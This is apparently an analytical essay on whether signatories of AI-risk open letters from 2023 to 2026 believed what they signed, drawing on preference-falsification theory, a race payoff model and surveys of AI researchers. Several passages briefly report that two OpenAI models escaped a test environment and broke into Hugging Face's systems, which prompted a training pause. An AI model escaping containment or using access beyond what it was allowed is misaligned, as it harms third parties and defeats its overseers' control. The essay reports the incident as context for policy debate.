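A supporter replied that coordination is hard and time may be short, so it is good to back such efforts if they are "in the ballpark of something you agree with". Similarly, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the letter's burden of proof for new systems came close to a ban, but he was still glad the letter existed and remarked that such letters are never ideal.

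The number of demands in the pause letter helps justify signing it despite some disagreement. The letter makes at least eleven separate demands: the pause, a government moratorium if companies delay, the safety protocols, a change in research priorities, and seven policies ranging from watermarking to liability. Suppose 95% of the people who favour the letter overall accept each demand, and their objections are independent. Only about 57% would then accept all eleven. Real objections tend to cluster, so the true share would be higher, but a rule against signing anything with a flaw would still exclude many sincere supporters.

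A commenter in the same discussion went further and argued that it made little sense to read the letter literally, and that it was better understood as an attempt to show that a range of people wanted slower progress. Marcus and Russell instead relied on the letter's exact words to show that it wouldn't ban AI research. Marcus wrote that people should judge it by what it says, and asked whether the critics had read it. Supporters are inconsistent if they hold critics to the exact words but don't hold signatories to them.

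The dispute depends on what an ordinary reader infers from a signature. Someone who reads in a newspaper that a professor signed a call for a six-month pause will conclude that she wants the pause and thinks companies are moving dangerously fast. The reader won't conclude anything about her views on watermarking, and probably won't know the letter mentions it. She can therefore reject the watermarking clause without misleading anybody, but if she rejects the pause, she misleads almost everyone who sees her name.

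By this test, Marcus and Mostaque acted honestly, because both wanted companies to slow down and said so. Marcus ran a smaller risk of misleading people about his reasons. Readers who missed his explanations might have thought he feared that machines would soon take over, which he didn't. Alessandro Perilli and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, the MIT interviewees who objected to the central demand, fail the test even if they signed for a good cause.

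The compromisers' claim that readers know a joint text is a compromise is doubtful. In Braghieri's experiment on campus opinions, listeners tended to take public statements at face value unless someone drew their attention to the speaker's image. Russell and Marcus were annoyed that some people thought a letter banned AI research when its text explicitly denies this. Readers who make that mistake are unlikely to be allowing for what each signatory privately thinks.

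Signatories can hardly defend signing the extinction statement as a compromise, because it is a single sentence with no minor clauses to disagree with. Roose began his New York Times report by saying industry leaders had warned that AI "might one day pose an existential threat". This was a fair summary of what they had signed, but it did not describe Schneier's view.

Publishing reservations helps, but a signature on a prominent website will usually reach more people than a blog post. Signing to build momentum can also conflict with signing to show what experts think. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, who planned to sign the pause letter, wrote that it was acceptable to sign letters that "aren't exactly the thing you want", to build momentum and common knowledge of people's opinions. A loosely worded letter gathers more names and so more momentum,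 but readers learn less about what the signatories believe.

The same commenter was most interested in a different kind of letter, modelled on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Signatories would support shutting down AI programmes only if a critical mass of other countries and companies did the same. In Kuran's terms, people could declare their thresholds without having to go first. Someone who thinks a pause by one country would be useless or dangerous could sign such a letter without misrepresenting her views.

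### Signatures and refusals that understate concern

Yudkowsky's essay appeared in Time on 29 March 2023, the day the letter reached the general public. He wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, and that he respected everyone who had signed. He refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it". He also objected to its emphasis on AI that can compete with humans, because he thought the decisive danger would come from AI smarter than humans.

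Yudkowsky would presumably have chosen a six-month pause over no pause in a secret vote, so counting him reduces net overshoot. Counting the LessWrong member who wanted a pause without the passages about government also reduces it, at least on the question of the pause itself.

Another contributor to that discussion expected very dangerous AI eventually and thought the world was extremely unprepared for it. But he feared that a ban on training larger models would push companies to find cleverer ways of using the same computing power, which he considered the greater danger. He said he didn't judge those who signed, but he declined to, so a count of signatures doesn't reflect how worried he was.

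These refusals show that some of the most worried people, as well as the least worried, did not sign the pause letter. The extinction statement could include more of these people because it proposed no remedy. Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* lists Yudkowsky among the statement's signatories. If that is right, he signed a statement much weaker than what he believes.

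Some people whose views were stronger than the pause letter's still signed it. According to Mowshowitz, Nate Soares endorsed Yudkowsky's essay more fully than the letter. Nell Watson, who works on ethical standards for AI with the engineering association IEEE, signed early, and friends and followers asked her why. In *Statement on the Open Letter on AI*, she admitted she doubted that a moratorium could work, because unscrupulous developers would ignore it and independent engineers were already building a lot on their own. But she found hope in the treaties on nuclear tests and the ozone layer, and thought that a strong taboo could make irresponsible developers lose access to cloud computing.

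Watson feared much worse than the letter described, so even its most dramatic lines did not exaggerate her opinion. She wrote that AI on its present course would "likely end civilization as we know it", and might also end the human species. The letter only asks whether we should risk losing control of civilisation.

Signing the letter could also make people seem more optimistic than they were. The letter ends with a promise of a flourishing future with AI and a long "AI summer". In a comment under O'Callahan's post, Josh Cogliati wrote that he had signed too, although he saw no hope of ever controlling superintelligent AI. He thought only that such an AI might turn out to be ethical.

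### What the cases show about social pressure

The table sorts twelve signatories by what they wrote or, in a few cases, by what others reported about them. Mostaque signed both texts but appears only under the one he explained.

| Reading | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | O'Callahan, Miller, Russell | Aaronson, if the report of his 2% is accurate |
| Agreement on balance | Marcus, Mostaque, Connor Leahy | None |
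| Instrumental signing | None | None |
| Bandwagon signing | None | None |
| Text weaker than belief | Soares, Watson, Cogliati | Yudkowsky |
| None of the five (misread the text) | None | Schneier |

None of the twelve cases shows social pressure to sign, and a few offer some evidence against it. O'Callahan worked for Google, one of the companies the letter asked to stop training larger models, so he had little reason to expect his employer to reward him for signing. Marcus reported "an immense amount of pushback" from almost every direction. Promoting the letter also brought him attention, including the most viewed tweet of his life, with over five million views, but he had been criticising the technology long before that. Schneier disowned the central claim of the extinction statement within two days, while the list of signatories was at its most prestigious. Someone who had signed for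 fear of what colleagues would think would probably have kept quiet for longer.

The empty row for instrumental signing is more suspicious, because two MIT interviewees described something close to it. Someone who signs a demand he rejects in order to influence regulators has good reason not to say so publicly, since that would weaken the effect. People who signed because others had would find it even harder to admit. The twelve are also better known or more talkative than most of the tens of thousands of signatories. Even if they were a random sample and all candid, finding no cases of social pressure among them would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to about 22% of signatories having signed because of it.

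## What signatories did and said afterwards

People who signed under social pressure have little reason to admit it, but they may stop supporting the cause once the pressure eases. A signatory of the 2023 texts could distance herself by asking the organisers to remove her name, disowning the text later, or acting contrary to it.

### Withdrawals and disavowals

There is no well-documented case of a prominent signatory asking the organisers of either text to remove their name. Early coverage could suggest otherwise. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that signatories of the pause letter had "walked back their positions", but its only examples, Gary Marcus and Emad Mostaque, voiced reservations without withdrawing. The researchers Reuters described as disowning the campaign had never signed the letter, and the well-known names the institute removed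 were forgeries.

Mostaque's reservations were more serious than his remark about not agreeing with everything suggests. Vice quotes him as tweeting that he found some interesting things in the letter but didn't think "a six month pause is the best idea", and the pause was the letter's central demand. He had also urged companies to "take a breath", so he may have wanted some other kind of halt, or preferred six months to nothing. Still, a newspaper reader who saw his name on the list would have thought he was keener on the pause than he was. His objection puts him closer to Ricardo Baeza-Yates, the MIT interviewee who thought the letter made the wrong request, than to Marcus.

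The pause letter's signature count fell by 1,895 between February and May 2026, more likely because duplicate or unverified names were removed than because signatories quietly withdrew. People who change their minds would probably leave a few at a time, but the total given by the Future of Life Institute then stayed the same until August. If all 1,895 were withdrawals, about 6% of signatories would have left.

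Even if nobody withdrew, that would be weak evidence of lasting support, because signatories who lose interest have no reason to tell the institute. It would be stronger evidence for famous signatories, because journalists were looking for defectors and would have reported one.

Bruce Schneier's post about the extinction statement remains the clearest disavowal of either text, but he had signed after misreading the statement, not because others had signed it.

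In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, Bengio says that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that an unexpected acceleration in AI had changed his opinion. He volunteered this at the time, even though it would have been more flattering to claim he had always seen the danger.

### Musk's new company

Company leaders are hard to judge because several signed a warning and then kept building the technology they had warned about. Elon Musk is the best-known example. Perrigo (2023) put his signature on the pause letter in the headline, *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. But Musk had registered an AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter. He announced it in July, and it introduced its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

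xAI may not have broken the letter's terms, because its own test results put Grok below GPT-4 when it came out. But the letter also condemned an "out-of-control race", and Musk was adding a competitor. The terms suited him, too. A six-month limit at the level of GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI, which had already reached that level, and left a newcomer free to catch up.

This doesn't show that Musk endorsed a demand he privately opposed, though it does look cynical. If he stood to gain from a pause, he had good reason to want one and would presumably have voted for it in a secret ballot. If he misstated anything, it was his reasons for wanting the pause or his estimate of the danger, which Kuran and Sunstein would call knowledge falsification. There is some evidence against that too. According to Vice, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, eight years before he had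 xAI to promote.

### Altman on regulation

Sam Altman has changed his public position on regulation twice since early 2023. On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement appeared, he told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. In May 2025 he told another Senate panel that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous, although he still favoured some rules.

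By the summer of 2026 he was talking about slowing down, and said on a July podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would support international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

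The extinction statement proposes no regulation, so Altman didn't contradict it in 2025. He may have thought that slow approvals would give China the lead, which would be more dangerous. But someone who ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war would normally want someone other than the manufacturer to decide what is safe to release. In 2023 the senators were alarmed and wanted proposals, while the 2025 hearing was about winning the AI race. Both times Altman leaned towards what his audience wanted to hear, as Kuran's theory predicts.

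The change in 2026 is easier to explain by new evidence. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI then paused training on its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks. The pause was short, but it was a real sacrifice that Altman had not made in 2023.

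He also told Fortune that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public in 2026, given growing concern about AI safety. Altman may have sacrificed very little by ruling out 2026. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that OpenAI's finance chief had told employees the month before that a listing could come as early as 2027.

### The charge that the warnings were advertising

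Critics have long accused AI executives of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful, or to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning group, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with openly released models. Yann LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei that month of trying to capture the regulators. Both critics know the technology well, though LeCun's employer, Meta, was releasing open models and would have suffered from tight rules on them.

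Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still faced the accusation in 2026. After he published an essay in September arguing that companies should slow down, the investor David Sacks and others quickly questioned his motives, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic did have shares to sell. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says the company was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion in the largest stock market listing in history.

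In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown through political committees, charities and research groups. There was certainly some coordination, since someone has to write an open letter and collect signatures. But people who campaign together usually agree with one another, so evidence of planning isn't evidence that the signatories were insincere.

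The main reply to the commercial charge is that several of these leaders expressed the same fear long before they had anything to advertise. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who signed the extinction statement, told the blogger Alexander Kruel in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. He thought the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate.

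Amodei's early record is less specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he was working on AI risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and links to a paper he co-wrote then. That paper deals with accidents caused by badly designed systems, such as a cleaning robot that knocks things over. It shows that he took safety seriously, but not that he already feared extinction.

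These early statements are strong evidence that the fear was not invented to sell chatbots. They are weaker evidence of what the same people believed in 2023, because people can become less worried as they get used to a technology and make money from it. The speakers also had some self-interest at the time. Legg's company already existed, and the danger of AI became part of the case for founding OpenAI as a nonprofit that researchers and donors should support.

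The extinction statement was also a poor way to capture regulators, because it didn't propose any regulation. Altman's licensing proposal suited that purpose much better, because a licence costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. But Altman argued against licences in 2025, when a company that wanted them mainly to keep out competitors still had reason to ask for them.

The advertising charge is harder to test. Warning that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful, as the executives must have known, but they could profit from the warning and still believe it. To show that the executives endorsed more than they believed, critics would need evidence that they privately thought the risk too small to be a global priority, and neither Ng nor LeCun produced any.

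### Racing while wanting a pause

Another objection is that anyone who truly feared extinction would stop. Max Tegmark told The Guardian six months after the pause letter that executives hadn't halted their work because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose there are two firms, and each can pause or race:

| | Firm B pauses | Firm B races |
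|---|---|---|
| **Firm A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both firms prefer a joint pause, worth 3 to each, to a joint race, worth 1 to each. But if B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by pausing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1. Either firm could sincerely sign a letter asking for a joint pause and still continue training its model.

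A firm that isn't worried would also race. Suppose it values a joint race at 3 and a joint pause at 2, and the other payoffs stay the same. It would vote against the joint pause in a secret ballot, but onlookers who see only the racing can't tell it apart from the worried firm.

Worried firms behave differently if a government imposes a penalty of 2 on any firm that races. A worried firm then gets 2 by racing alone and −1 if both race, so it is better off pausing whatever its rival does. If both firms are worried, both pause and get 3 instead of 1, so they should welcome a rule that would punish them for racing. Two unworried firms would lose from the same rule, since each previously got 3 when both raced and can now get at most 2. A request for regulation is therefore ambiguous when critics suspect regulatory capture, because a firm trapped in a race has a sincere reason to ask for it. The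 harm the proposed rule would do to the firm itself is more revealing than the request.

The trap is a weaker excuse for racing than company leaders sometimes imply, because the payoffs have to include the harm that a firm's own work might do. In the example, a firm gains 1 point by joining a race the other firm has already joined. Suppose it also values human survival at 500 points, which the table leaves out. If joining raises the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.5 points, so the firm joins. If joining raises it by a full percentage point, the expected loss is 5 points, and the firm should stay out even if everyone else continues. A leader can therefore think the race as a whole is very dangerous and still take part, but only if he thinks his own company adds little danger or makes up for it by being more careful.

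Amodei makes the second argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that leaving the technology alone may simply put it in the hands of authoritarian governments, and that Anthropic has tried to make companies compete on safety. Musk could argue similarly about xAI. But the founders of every new company can believe they will be more careful than the others, and each new company adds to the competition.

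Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disputes that a lab must lose by slowing down alone. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports him saying that Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety without asking any other lab to wait. He argued that customers don't want agents that disobey them and that companies are liable for the damage they cause. If he is right, a lab can benefit from pausing alone, and a leader who says he would slow down if others did has much less excuse for not doing so. But Zuckerberg was describing the delay of one product. Customers can punish a company for a chatbot that ignores instructions, but nobody could punish it after human extinction, so the market gives much less protection against the danger named in the 2023 statement.

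### Telling the explanations apart

A leader who signs a warning and then acts against it may never have believed it, may have changed his mind, or may be caught in the trap. Each explanation leads to somewhat different expectations:

| Evidence | Never believed it | Changed his mind | Caught in the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private remarks | Less worried than public ones | Match his public ones at each date | As worried as public ones, or more |
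| Timing of a change in position | Follows the audience or the reward | Follows new evidence that he can name | Follows what rivals do |
| Response to a binding limit on all companies | Looks for reasons to refuse | Depends on what he now believes | Accepts |
| Cheap safety measures his company can take alone | Neglects them when nobody is watching | Depends on what he now believes | Takes them without waiting |

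Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the industry was gambling with people's lives, said that executives voice more fear in private than in the press (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). If so, their public statements understate their beliefs. Coxon was trying to alarm people and had an interest in portraying his former bosses as secretly frightened, but a sceptic would expect a disillusioned insider to report the opposite, that executives laughed about the risk in private.

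Amodei's change of position on when to slow down is well documented. In 2023 he signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter. In 2026, The Indian Express quoted him as saying that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. His two decisions in 2023 are consistent, because a danger can deserve priority years before it is time to slow down. He said he changed his mind in 2026 because AI's contribution to AI research had sped up progress and because of the attack on Hugging Face. Both developments were public or soon became public, which makes his explanation easier to check than a claim about a private change of heart.

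The most informative test of what signatories believed is how they respond to a binding limit, which requires a government willing to impose one. Until then, leaders can support a joint slowdown without giving up much.

### Who signed again

If many signatories had overstated their support in 2023, they should have become harder to recruit once AI safety lost some of its prestige. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that demanded much more than a six-month pause. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

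Bengio, Stuart Russell, Steve Wozniak and Yuval Noah Harari, four of the five signatories listed first on the early copy of the pause letter, also signed the 2025 statement, which went further than the earlier ones. So did Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the extinction statement. Musk, the fifth, did not sign, and neither did Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, who also run AI companies.

The executives' absence does not prove that they had lost their earlier concern, because they had never endorsed a prohibition. Supporting one would also have been awkward for people whose companies were openly trying to build superintelligence. The four repeat signers are better evidence, though they are an unusual group. Russell and Bengio had helped with the pause letter, and the most committed people tend to be listed first and to be among the first invited to sign the next statement. It is unclear how many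 of the letter's other signatories signed again.

Even so, the timing of the 2025 statement makes it a useful test. American politics had turned towards winning the AI race, as Altman's testimony that May illustrates, and the most frightening incidents had not yet happened. People who had signed in 2023 only because concern was fashionable could easily have stayed silent.

The next large letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from inside the industry. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the speed of automated AI research. They explain that competitive pressure keeps every company and country from slowing down alone, which is the dilemma shown in the payoff table. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it was released on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*),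 and the total soon passed 1,200.

Only employees of AI companies could sign, so most of the 2023 academics were not eligible and their absence is not evidence of their views. Signatories Amodei, Dawn Song of Meta and Anca Dragan of Google had also signed the extinction statement three years earlier. Other senior signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI.

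This letter is a poor test of whether support faded, because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face about a week before. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that until the attack he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, and that OpenAI in particular might now need to halt and fix its models. An engineer who signed that week may have been expressing a long-held fear or a new one prompted by the attack, so a rise in support at that point can't show how deep support had been before.

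### Employees among colleagues

The 2026 employees are closer to the people in Kuran's model than most of the 2023 signatories were. An employee's colleagues can look up whether she signed, and her managers decide her pay, whereas a professor could ignore an email from a nonprofit and hardly anyone would know. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed the 2026 letter, the company publicly supported it, and OpenAI endorsed it too. Signing was therefore plainly safe, though declining might not have got anyone into trouble either.

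The turnout suggests that there wasn't much pressure. Mowshowitz reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask, who counted names on the letter's website and took the number of employees from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees (rounded) | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,600 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,500 | 350 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,200 | 199 |

At Anthropic, where support from leadership was strongest, nine out of ten employees had not signed by that evening. In Kuran's model, people endorse what they privately reject only when they expect it to have a great deal of support, and an Anthropic employee would have seen that only a small minority of colleagues had signed. LinkedIn's figures are rough, and many employees may not have heard of the letter before its release, but neither problem is likely to hide a rush to sign.

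Anthropic employees were about five times as likely to sign as Google employees. Encouragement from Anthropic's leaders could explain this, and so could self-selection. Anthropic has advertised itself as the safety-minded company from the beginning, so many of its staff presumably joined because they were already worried about AI.

Mowshowitz observes that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. In the worked example where social reward counts twice as much as integrity, a member of a leadership team will refuse if she expects 10% of her colleagues to sign and will sign if she expects 80% to, whatever she believes. If anyone signed in 2026 because others did, it was probably executives who knew one another well and noticed who hadn't signed.

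Meta provides a rough comparison because it declined to comment on the letter, while Anthropic and OpenAI praised it. Zhao, Song and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk, signed anyway. Seven weeks later, Zuckerberg publicly rejected a coordinated slowdown, which makes their signatures look more independent. Mowshowitz found Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing from the list. Its employees may not have been worried, or worried ones may have kept quiet because Musk had not signalled approval. Kuran's theory also covers the second possibility, which would mean that the list understated concern.

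Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause", but wanted the option of slowing down later. Signing the letter meant supporting only that option, so they weren't endorsing more than they believed. Some signatories had doubts even about the option. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes published comments by Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

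When the website listed 1,171 signatories, 76 people had added comments. Commenters could state their reservations next to their names, whereas the 2023 signatories had needed a blog post or a tweet. But readers still got a stronger impression than the text supports. Gold's CNN headline was that the employees were calling for a slowdown, although Sawyer doubted that a slowdown would help and the letter didn't include a request for an immediate one.

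### The replies to Amodei's essay

The closest thing to a cascade in this history came on Saturday 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his essay. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs, which rarely agree, endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. The first endorsement could well have made it safer for rivals to follow and more awkward for them to stay silent.

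They may also have announced their views in quick succession because they had already reached similar conclusions separately and somebody then gave them an occasion. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, and his company had published its call for national rules only days before. All the labs had seen the same incidents.

The speakers committed to quite different things in their replies. Amodei proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside their offices with access similar to an employee's, that democracies coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that those democracies then negotiate with authoritarian governments. Infobae points out that Anthropic bound itself only to the first of these, which lets outsiders watch the company without slowing it down. Altman promised to do the same with evaluators. He also wrote that companies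 needn't wait for an exemption from competition law before starting work on shared safety standards. But he said that limiting the pace of progress didn't mean stopping it, and that progress would remain rapid.

Musk's reply, "Dario is right", committed him to nothing. International Business Times notes that Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres. The reply is consistent with the fear he has voiced for over a decade, with courtesy to a client, and with wanting his competitors to slow down, so it adds almost nothing to what people already knew about his private beliefs.

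Zuckerberg's refusal is better evidence of how much pressure there was. He ran one of the largest AI companies, and his competitors had just endorsed a slower pace, yet he said that each lab should look after its own safety. He supported independent evaluators as industry best practice and suggested that labs spend most of their computing power on products for people instead of racing to make AI improve itself. Evidently a leader could reject the central idea, accept the parts he liked and present the result as the responsible choice, and as long as executives who disagree can do that, they don't need to pretend to agree.

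## What anonymous surveys show about private belief

Zuckerberg and the executives he disagreed with were all speaking in public. In an anonymous survey, a researcher's colleagues never learn her answers, so she has little to gain from sounding more worried than she is. Surveys of AI researchers are therefore the closest thing to Kuran's secret ballot, but they cover the whole profession and can't show what any particular signatory privately believed.

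### The same question over eight years

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2023 round is especially useful because it ran from 5 to 24 October, less than five months after the extinction statement came out.

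In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says that for that round her team wrote individually to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI research venues. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team paid participants and sent many reminders. About 15% of those invited, or 2,778 people, took part.

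According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The other respondents answered one of two similar questions, one of which was about the next hundred years. Respondents also estimated the chance that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median was 5% for three of these four questions and 10% for the other.

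AI Impacts released the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, using answers it had collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the team invited 19,874 people and 2,052 replied, a response rate of 10%. The team analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the extinction question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of that question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

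| Fieldwork | Respondents | Median probability of an outcome as bad as extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | At least 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 5% (10% in one version) |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% |

The 2016 figure, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), is for the "extremely bad" question only.

Researchers were probably only a little more worried at the end of 2024 than in late 2023. The median answer doubled over those 14 months, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump when a few people change their answers. For example, if 52 people in a hundred say 5% or less and the other 48 say 10% or more, the median is 5%. If three people then move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, while the mean rises by 0.15 points.

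### Were there enough believers to fill the list?

The Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement with more than 350 signatures. If fewer than 350 experts had privately thought the danger substantial, some people would have had to sign without thinking so.

In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The preprint of that article, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), has the more exact shares of 37.8% and 51.4%. Applied to all 2,778 respondents, they come to

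0.378 × 2,778 ≈ 1,050 people
0.514 × 2,778 ≈ 1,428 people

Even the lower number is three times the number of signatures. It is also based on the assumption that all of the roughly 17,000 researchers who didn't reply thought the risk was below 10%. If their views were similar to the respondents', the pool would be about 7,560 people, and the organisers needed signatures from fewer than one in twenty of them.

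The statement may have caused some of those beliefs, since the survey came after it. The 2022 round avoids this problem because it ended before ChatGPT launched and long before either text was published. A median of at least 5% means that at least 369 of the 738 respondents gave 5% or more. That is barely enough people to fill the list, but it includes only those who had published at two conferences and answered the survey.

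So the organisers could have filled the list with sincere signatures alone, but whether they did depends on whom they invited. If they had sent the statement to 700 researchers chosen at random, and 40% of researchers privately agreed with it, about 280 of those invited would have agreed. At least 70 of 350 signatures would then have come from people who disagreed. The center approached people selectively and probably knew that many of them were worried, so it had less need for reluctant signatories. Some signatories were also executives and public figures, whose views a survey of published researchers doesn't measure.

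The same calculation is less reassuring for the pause letter, because someone can believe that AI is dangerous without wanting a pause. AI Impacts also asked respondents what global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In December 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, Portfolio reports. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% in 2023 to 9%.

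Someone who wanted a six-month pause might have chosen only "somewhat slower", since six months is a tenth of five years. Even so, at most a third of the field favoured anything like what the letter asked for, and just as many wanted to speed up. AI researchers in general did not want to slow down, despite the letter's tens of thousands of signatures. That doesn't make the signatures insincere, because a third of 20,000 researchers is nearly 7,000 people, and most of the letter's signatories came from outside that group anyway.

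### How likely extinction has to be

The extinction statement says that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so how large a risk it requires depends partly on how bad one expects those to be. A rough way to compare them is by expected deaths. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance this century of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity. With eight billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths. Extinction from AI would have to have probability p, where

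p × 8 billion = 80 million

which gives p = 1%. If she thinks such a war half as likely, 0.5% is enough. On the first assumption, the median researcher's 5% in 2023 is five times what the statement requires.

The survey question covers more than extinction, though. A respondent who says 5% might mean a 0.5% chance that everyone dies and a 4.5% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Her estimate for extinction alone would then be below the 1% threshold, but she might still sign because she thinks permanent disempowerment is nearly as bad.

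Another estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and experienced forecasters estimated such risks and debated them. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's figure for human extinction from AI this century as about 3%, or 240 million expected deaths, which was the specialists' estimate. The tournament's superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, put the risk well below 1%. A superforecaster could therefore reject the statement if she cared only about people alive today and was as worried about nuclear war as the researcher in the example.

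Counting future generations lowers the threshold, because extinction would prevent them from existing while most wars and pandemics would not. Doubting that anyone can reduce the risk raises the threshold. If nobody knew how to make AI safer, a 5% risk might deserve less money than a 1% risk that a treaty could halve. Most AI researchers don't seem that pessimistic, since 72% of respondents in December 2024 wanted more or much more research on AI safety, though some may have had safety problems much smaller than extinction in mind.

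People can also be optimistic about AI and still sign honestly. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views. The surveys suggest that a majority of researchers could well have accepted the center's sentence in a secret ballot, though nobody asked them about the sentence itself.

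### Surveys that found other worries

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. In response to an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as their main one, Portfolio reports. That is about 120 people, far fewer than signed the extinction statement.

The two results are compatible because, as the MIT interviews showed, people who talk mostly about other problems may still take extinction seriously. AI Impacts' own respondents also put other worries first. In December 2024, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. The center's sentence is about a global priority, which need not be anyone's main concern, so the 3% isn't a good estimate of how many people would have agreed with that sentence.

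O'Donovan's survey also had a response rate of only 4%, and the team excluded about a fifth of the completed answers, according to AI Impacts. Grace has an interest in defending her own survey, but such a low response rate makes it hard to know whom the 3% represents.

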